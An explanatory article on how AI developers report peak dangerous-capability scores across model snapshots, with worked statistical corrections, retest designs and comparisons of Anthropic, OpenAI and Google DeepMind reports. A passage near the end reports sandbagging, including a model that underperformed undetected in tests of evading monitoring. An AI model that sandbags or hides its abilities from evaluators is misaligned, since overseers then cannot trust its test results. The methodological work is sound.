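Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing all the scores would let readers apply the corrections themselves. If the scores aren't published, an outsider with access to the same model and set-up can still run a fresh test, which is valid no matter how many tries came before it.

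## How developers report peak dangerous-capability results, and how to correct them

Outsiders usually have to look in the system card or model report, which developers publish when they release a model, to learn how many results a peak score was chosen from and how the developer chose it. Developers differ in which result they report there, and may judge one test by its average and another by its best run in the same card.

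### Anthropic's Claude 4 card

For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores from every snapshot, but the public card mostly covers the final models.

The exceptions are easy to miss. In one task, the model teaches a four-legged robot to move, and a score of 1 meets the threshold. The card's summary lists Claude Sonnet 4's score as about 1, but the detailed results list its highest score as 0.35 and mention an earlier snapshot that scored at the threshold. On one of two long virology tasks, the published scores are the highest across several snapshots. Sonnet 4's score there also includes work by a second version of the model, because the main version refused part of the task.

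The statistic that Anthropic compared with its threshold also varied from test to test:

| Test | Statistic and threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 hard software problems | Average over 10 runs, above 50% | 16.6 of 42 (40%) |
| Removing near-duplicate data | Share of successful trials, 20% | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Speeding up language-model training | Average speed-up, 4× | 2.99× |
| Teaching a robot to move | Best run, 1 | 1.25 |
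| Long virology task | Best of five, 0.5 to rule danger out and 0.8 to rule it in | 0.83 |
| Creative biology | Average, no fixed threshold | 0.45 |

On the training task, both models had runs that beat the 4× threshold but neither beat it on average, so the choice of statistic decided the outcome. On creative biology, taking the best of 30 answers to each question would have raised Opus 4's score from 0.45 to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct.

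Some scores above the threshold could easily be luck. Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8 of 29 trials at removing duplicates, or 28%, which is above the 20% threshold. If its true success rate were exactly 20% and the trials were independent, it would do at least that well 21% of the time. The same calculation gives 3% for Opus 4, which succeeded in 15 of 46 trials.

### Reports from 2026

In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshot by default. It still tests several snapshots and considers both the release candidates and the trend during training when assessing risk.

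One test asks the model to design RNA sequences. Anthropic ran it eight times, scored each attempt by its best sequence, and compared the average of those eight scores with the results of 57 human participants graded the same way. More attempts would make this average more precise without raising it, but the best of eight attempts would be about 1.4 standard deviations above the average through luck alone.

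The main table of biology scores has no error bars, which matters most for close results such as Opus 4.8's 0.77 on a virology task where Anthropic counts scores above 0.80 as notable. A chart of the RNA results shows individual attempts but omits those below the human median, so readers can't see the full spread. Anthropic also added two new measures for the RNA test after finding that they separated recent models better. It kept its benchmarks on the original measures, so the model didn't get two more chances to cross a threshold.

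Much of the card's argument relies on a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Because Opus 4.8 seemed no more capable, Anthropic ran only automated biology tests, without expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. Anthropic also assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparison, judging that it poses no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Comparisons like these need error bars on both models' scores.

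OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it reports a worst case, in which the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts, and shows how the pass rate changes with n. These tests measure safeguards, but developers could report dangerous capabilities the same way, with the number of attempts beside every maximum. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models and so may not match the scores published at launch.

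Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* uses thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations and a broader assessment, in which the company analyses the model's capabilities and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A noisy peak score fits naturally into this process as an early warning that prompts a closer look.

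### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard for chemical and biological tests has 28 criteria. They expect the mean and the maximum to usually be the most informative results, and accept that the maximum may deserve extra weight. For full credit, a developer has to justify its choice of statistic, give a measure of uncertainty and state the number of runs. It also has to identify the versions it tested and disclose whether it chose its score ranges before or after the test. The standard calls for results under other test conditions, partly to discourage cherry-picking.

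None of the criteria requires a correction for taking the maximum, but together they give readers enough information to make one. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and its best run scores 68.8%. If the runs differed only by chance, the best of ten would average about 60% and would reach 68.8% only about 4% of the time. A reader could therefore suspect that the best run differed in some other way, and in the example it used a prompt with a more academic framing.

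Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, then settled disagreements with the third author. The researchers also invited the companies to object.

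Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and seven were met in none. The counts for individual tests were lower. The best-documented test in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23. All three companies used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only the other two gave human experts' scores. Readers needed both to tell whether a model had beaten the experts.

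None of the three reports gave full details of elicitation or stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish, in advance, a non-binding set of results that would point to a higher risk. Their study covers only three reports and one area of risk, and they have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### Comparing the costs of misses and false alarms

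A developer could defend reporting the peak score without correction by arguing that a false alarm leads to more testing or a delayed release, whereas missing a dangerous capability could contribute to a catastrophe. The same reasoning underlies the advice from drug trials not to apply corrections when testing for serious known side effects.

The argument for correction is that an alarm helps only if people act on it. If most alarms turn out to be false, staff may start to explain them away, or the developer may raise the threshold until the alarms stop.

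The running example can test both arguments. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one of the twelve snapshots has a true rate of 60%, and otherwise all twelve are at 40%. Let R be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of a rule, measured in false alarms, is

0.95 × false alarm rate + 0.05 × R × miss rate.

The uncorrected line at 25 of 50 has a false alarm rate of 71% and a miss rate of 2%. The Bonferroni line at 30 has rates of 4% and 42%. These miss rates are slightly lower than those for the dangerous snapshot alone, because a chance alarm on a harmless snapshot also counts as a detection. The two rules do equally well when a miss is about 31 times as bad as a false alarm (R ≈ 31), and the uncorrected line does better when R is higher.

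That ratio depends heavily on how likely danger was to begin with. If the chance is 20%, the uncorrected peak is better once R exceeds about 7. If it is 1%, R has to exceed about 160. For a catastrophic risk, R may be higher than 160, so the argument for the uncorrected peak is strong as long as people respond to every alarm.

But only 7% of the uncorrected alarms would be real, compared with 43% of the Bonferroni alarms. An uncorrected alarm only slightly raises the chance of danger from the developer's initial 5%, so staff have good reason to doubt it. If they respond to every Bonferroni alarm but ignore more than about 40% of the uncorrected ones, regardless of which are real, the uncorrected rule misses more dangerous snapshots than Bonferroni does. The case for the raw peak therefore depends on staff continuing to respond to most of its alarms, which is hard when so few are real.

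How much a false alarm matters also depends on how the developer responds. Anthropic already applies its CB-1 protections to its most capable public models by default, so another false alarm at that level would have little effect on the company. A false alarm that stops a release is much more disruptive.

### Alarms that developers discount

Anthropic's cards describe several tests that became less informative after models passed them. The threshold for one virology test was the experts' average score of 22.1%. When Anthropic assessed Claude 4, it called this test saturated because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts. It also called the duplicate-removal test saturated after both Claude 4 models passed it, and no longer considered it valid for ruling out dangerous ability.

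Anthropic's threshold for a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening also became stricter in one respect. In 2025, a model met the threshold if its DNA design for at least one pathogen was viable and got past multiple screening methods. By the time of the Opus 4.8 card, a design had to get past all of the methods to raise high concern.

These examples show that developers discount alarms and change thresholds, but they don't show that repeated testing was the reason. The virology scores were too far above the threshold to be luck, and a test that is too easy needs replacing. Anthropic declined to use its creative biology test as strong evidence of safety, partly because comparing each model with the last can hide when gradual gains in ability cross an important threshold.

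Raising the alarm threshold can be valid if the developer does it before seeing the scores. For twelve snapshots, the Bonferroni correction raises it from 25 to 30 correct answers. But if the best snapshot gets 29 and the developer then sets the threshold at 30, no alarm sounds. A developer who always raises the threshold above the best score will never have an alarm.

### Screening first, then confirming

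A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by using the raw peak only to decide what to test again. In the running example, the snapshot with the highest score on 50 questions gets a second test on 200 new questions, and only the second test can set off the alarm. The alarm threshold is 92 correct answers, the lowest total that keeps the false-alarm rate under 5%.

If every snapshot has a true rate of 40% or less, the one the developer picks does too, however lucky it was in the screen. It therefore reaches 92 on the new questions with probability at most

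P(X ≥ 92) ≈ 4.9%, for 200 questions and a true rate of 40%.

This limit stays the same whether the developer screened twelve snapshots or a thousand.

If one dangerous snapshot has a true rate of 60% and the harmless ones have a rate of 40%, the dangerous one scores highest in the screen 86% of the time. It is then almost certain to reach 92 in the second test. If a harmless snapshot scores highest instead, the second test raises an alarm about 5% of the time. The total chance of an alarm is 87%, so the miss rate is 13%.

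| Rule | Questions | False alarm, all at 40% | Miss, one at 60% | Miss, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw peak, alarm at 25 of 50 | 600 | 71% | 2% | 14% |
| Bonferroni, alarm at 30 of 50 | 600 | 4.0% | 42% | 87% |
| Bonferroni, alarm at 38 of 66 | 792 | 3.6% | 29% | 84% |
| Retest the best, alarm at 92 of 200 | 800 | 4.9% | 13% | 58% |
| Retest the best two, alarm at 95 of 200 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 5% | 49% |

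Using the 200 extra questions for a retest lowers the miss rate more than spreading them over all twelve snapshots. With 66 questions per snapshot and a Bonferroni correction, the miss rate for a 60% snapshot is 29%, more than twice the rate with a retest.

A snapshot with a true rate of 50% is much harder to detect. It ranks first in the screen only 45% of the time, but when it does, it reaches 92 in 88.5% of retests. Most misses therefore happen in the screen, so lowering the line below 92 would prevent few of them. Retesting the top two snapshots helps more, with the line raised to 95 to offset the second chance of a false alarm. Longer screening tests would also help.

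Retesting also changes how bad a miss must be to justify using the raw peak. With a 5% chance of danger, and ignoring the burden of the extra questions, the raw peak is better than retesting the best snapshot only if a miss is more than about 110 times as bad as a false alarm. If the developer retests the best two, the ratio rises to about 400. About half of the alarms from a single retest would be real, so staff would have much less reason to ignore them.

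The developer could use fewer questions by retesting only when the peak is at least 25. This lowers the false alarm rate to 3.5% and raises the miss rate for a 60% snapshot by less than one percentage point. If all twelve snapshots have a true rate of 35%, about four screens in five need no second test.

While the retest is under way, the raw peak can still justify precautions that are easy to apply and reverse, such as restricting access to the snapshot. Anthropic did something similar for a whole model when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a provisional measure. In a trial of planning for biological weapons, people with access to the model scored 63% on average and those without it scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic considered ratios up to 2.8 acceptable, but the result was too close to that limit for it to rule out a dangerous level of help. The caution was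 sensible because each average had a margin of 13 points. If the group without access had scored 20%, the ratio would have been about 3.2.

Finding 200 new questions is realistic for some multiple-choice tests but not for all dangerous-capability tests. One of Anthropic's sets on biological weapons has 33 questions, with answers graded by experts, and Anthropic calls the results highly variable. For a test like that, the confirming stage may have to use a different kind of evidence, such as a trial with human participants, and the developer should decide in advance what result would count as confirmation.

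### Ruling a capability out

Most of Anthropic's Claude 4 tests were meant to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. To show that, the developer has to reject the opposite null hypothesis, that at least one snapshot has a true rate of 40% or more. The highest score is the right score for this test, and it needs no correction for the number of snapshots.

Suppose the developer declares all twelve snapshots safe only if each scores 13 or less out of 50. The declaration is wrong if any snapshot has a true rate of at least 40%, but such a snapshot would score 13 or less at most 2.8% of the time. Adding snapshots can't raise the chance of this mistake above 2.8%, because every added snapshot must also score 13 or less.

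For a low score to be good evidence of safety, however, the line has to be as low as 13. A snapshot with a true rate of 40% scores below 25 about 90% of the time, so staying under the alarm line is very weak evidence of safety. Anthropic's duplicate-removal test has the same problem. Ruling out a 20% success rate at the 5% error level would require at most one success in 29 trials. Five successes, or 17%, would fall under the threshold but wouldn't rule out a true rate of 20%.

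Such a low line makes short tests hard to pass. If the twelve snapshots each have a true rate of 20%, they all score 13 or less only 24% of the time. With 100 questions each, the line is 31 and they all pass 96% of the time. This gives a developer who wants to show safety a reason to run longer tests.

### Scores that are too low

A developer can also select for low scores. Suppose it reruns a test whenever the score sets off the alarm, and publishes the first score below 25. A snapshot with a true rate of 50% will produce such a score within three tries 83% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will do so within twelve tries about half the time. The developer can avoid stopping early on either a safe-looking or a dangerous-looking result by fixing the number of tests in advance and publishing every score.

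Weak elicitation can hide an ability even when the test is run only once. Suppose a model can score 60% with good prompts and tools but averages only 35% with the ones the testers use. On a 200-question test, a developer might claim to rule out a true score of 40% if the model got 68 or fewer right, which would happen 41% of the time. With 1,000 questions and a cutoff of 374, the developer would wrongly clear the model 95% of the time. Adding questions makes this mistake more likely because the test then measures the 35% rate more precisely.

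Anthropic's cards include possible cases of this. On a set of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suggested that part of the gap might come from prompts and settings that its staff had optimised mainly for the older model. All the scores were well below the rule-out threshold of 0.6, but a similar gap could matter if scores were closer to the threshold.

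An automated grader can also lower a score by mistake. On the DNA-screening test, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview, a generally stronger model, succeeded for none. Anthropic thinks this was mainly because the grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach that Mythos Preview took. If so, the zero was poor evidence that Mythos Preview was safe.

Results also depend on which version of the model is tested. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if developers publish results only for models with safeguards, those models can look less dangerous than they would be once someone bypasses the safeguards. Results for the final model with its safeguards describe what ordinary users get, but checking a threshold for stolen or jailbroken models requires results without safeguards.

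A model might also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in tests designed to push it to evade monitoring. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic checked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including some from partly trained snapshots. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that such a check relies on the model revealing its intention in its visible reasoning. If a sample of 1,000 contained no cases, the developer could conclude that visible sandbagging occurred in less than about 0.3% of transcripts, but it couldn't tell how often the model sandbagged without showing it.

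### What a corrected report contains

The developer can put everything a reader needs into a short table. Here is one for the twelve scores from the previous section, in which the best snapshot got 26 out of 50 and then 84 out of 200 on new questions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Looks taken | Twelve snapshots, 50 questions each, one elicitation setting, and one retest on 200 new questions |
| Selection rule, fixed in advance | Retest the highest scorer, alarm at 92 of 200 |
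| All scores | 26, 25, 24, 23, 22, 21, 20, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 13 of 50, then 84 of 200 |
| Anytime-valid p-value | 0.40, from evidence that peaked at 2.5 during the retest |
| Corrected estimate | 42%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 49% |
| Power of the whole procedure | 87% if one snapshot is at 60%, 42% if one is at 50%, with the rest at 40% |

The list of looks should include abandoned runs, other elicitation settings and any early checks of the retest. The developer should also explain why it excluded any result and say whether it knew the score when it did so.

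In this example, the evidence comes from a bet on each new answer, and the peak of 2.5 is an assumed value. The developer doesn't need an anytime-valid p-value to apply the threshold of 92, because it looks at the total only once. An ordinary p-value for the retest would be 0.31. The anytime-valid p-value matters only if somebody checked the results early or may add questions later. In either case, the developer should publish the current evidence as well as the peak.

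Readers can use the power figures to judge how reassuring the absence of an alarm is. The procedure would probably have caught a true rate of 60%, but it would have missed a true rate of 50% more often than not.

Some questions and results may be too sensitive to publish. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and scores for weapons tests but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent party that can publicly vouch for them. The number of looks, the selection rule and the statistical power would rarely help an attacker, so a developer can usually publish those even when it must keep the questions secret.

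The snapshot in the example got 84 answers right, which is too few to raise an alarm but too many to show that it is below the threshold. Ruling out a true rate of 40% would have required 68 or fewer correct answers. Any total from 69 to 91 is inconclusive, and the developer should report it that way. A snapshot with a true rate of exactly 40% scores in that range about 90% of the time. Anthropic's virology task has a similar middle range, between 0.5 and 0.8, where Anthropic requires further evaluation.
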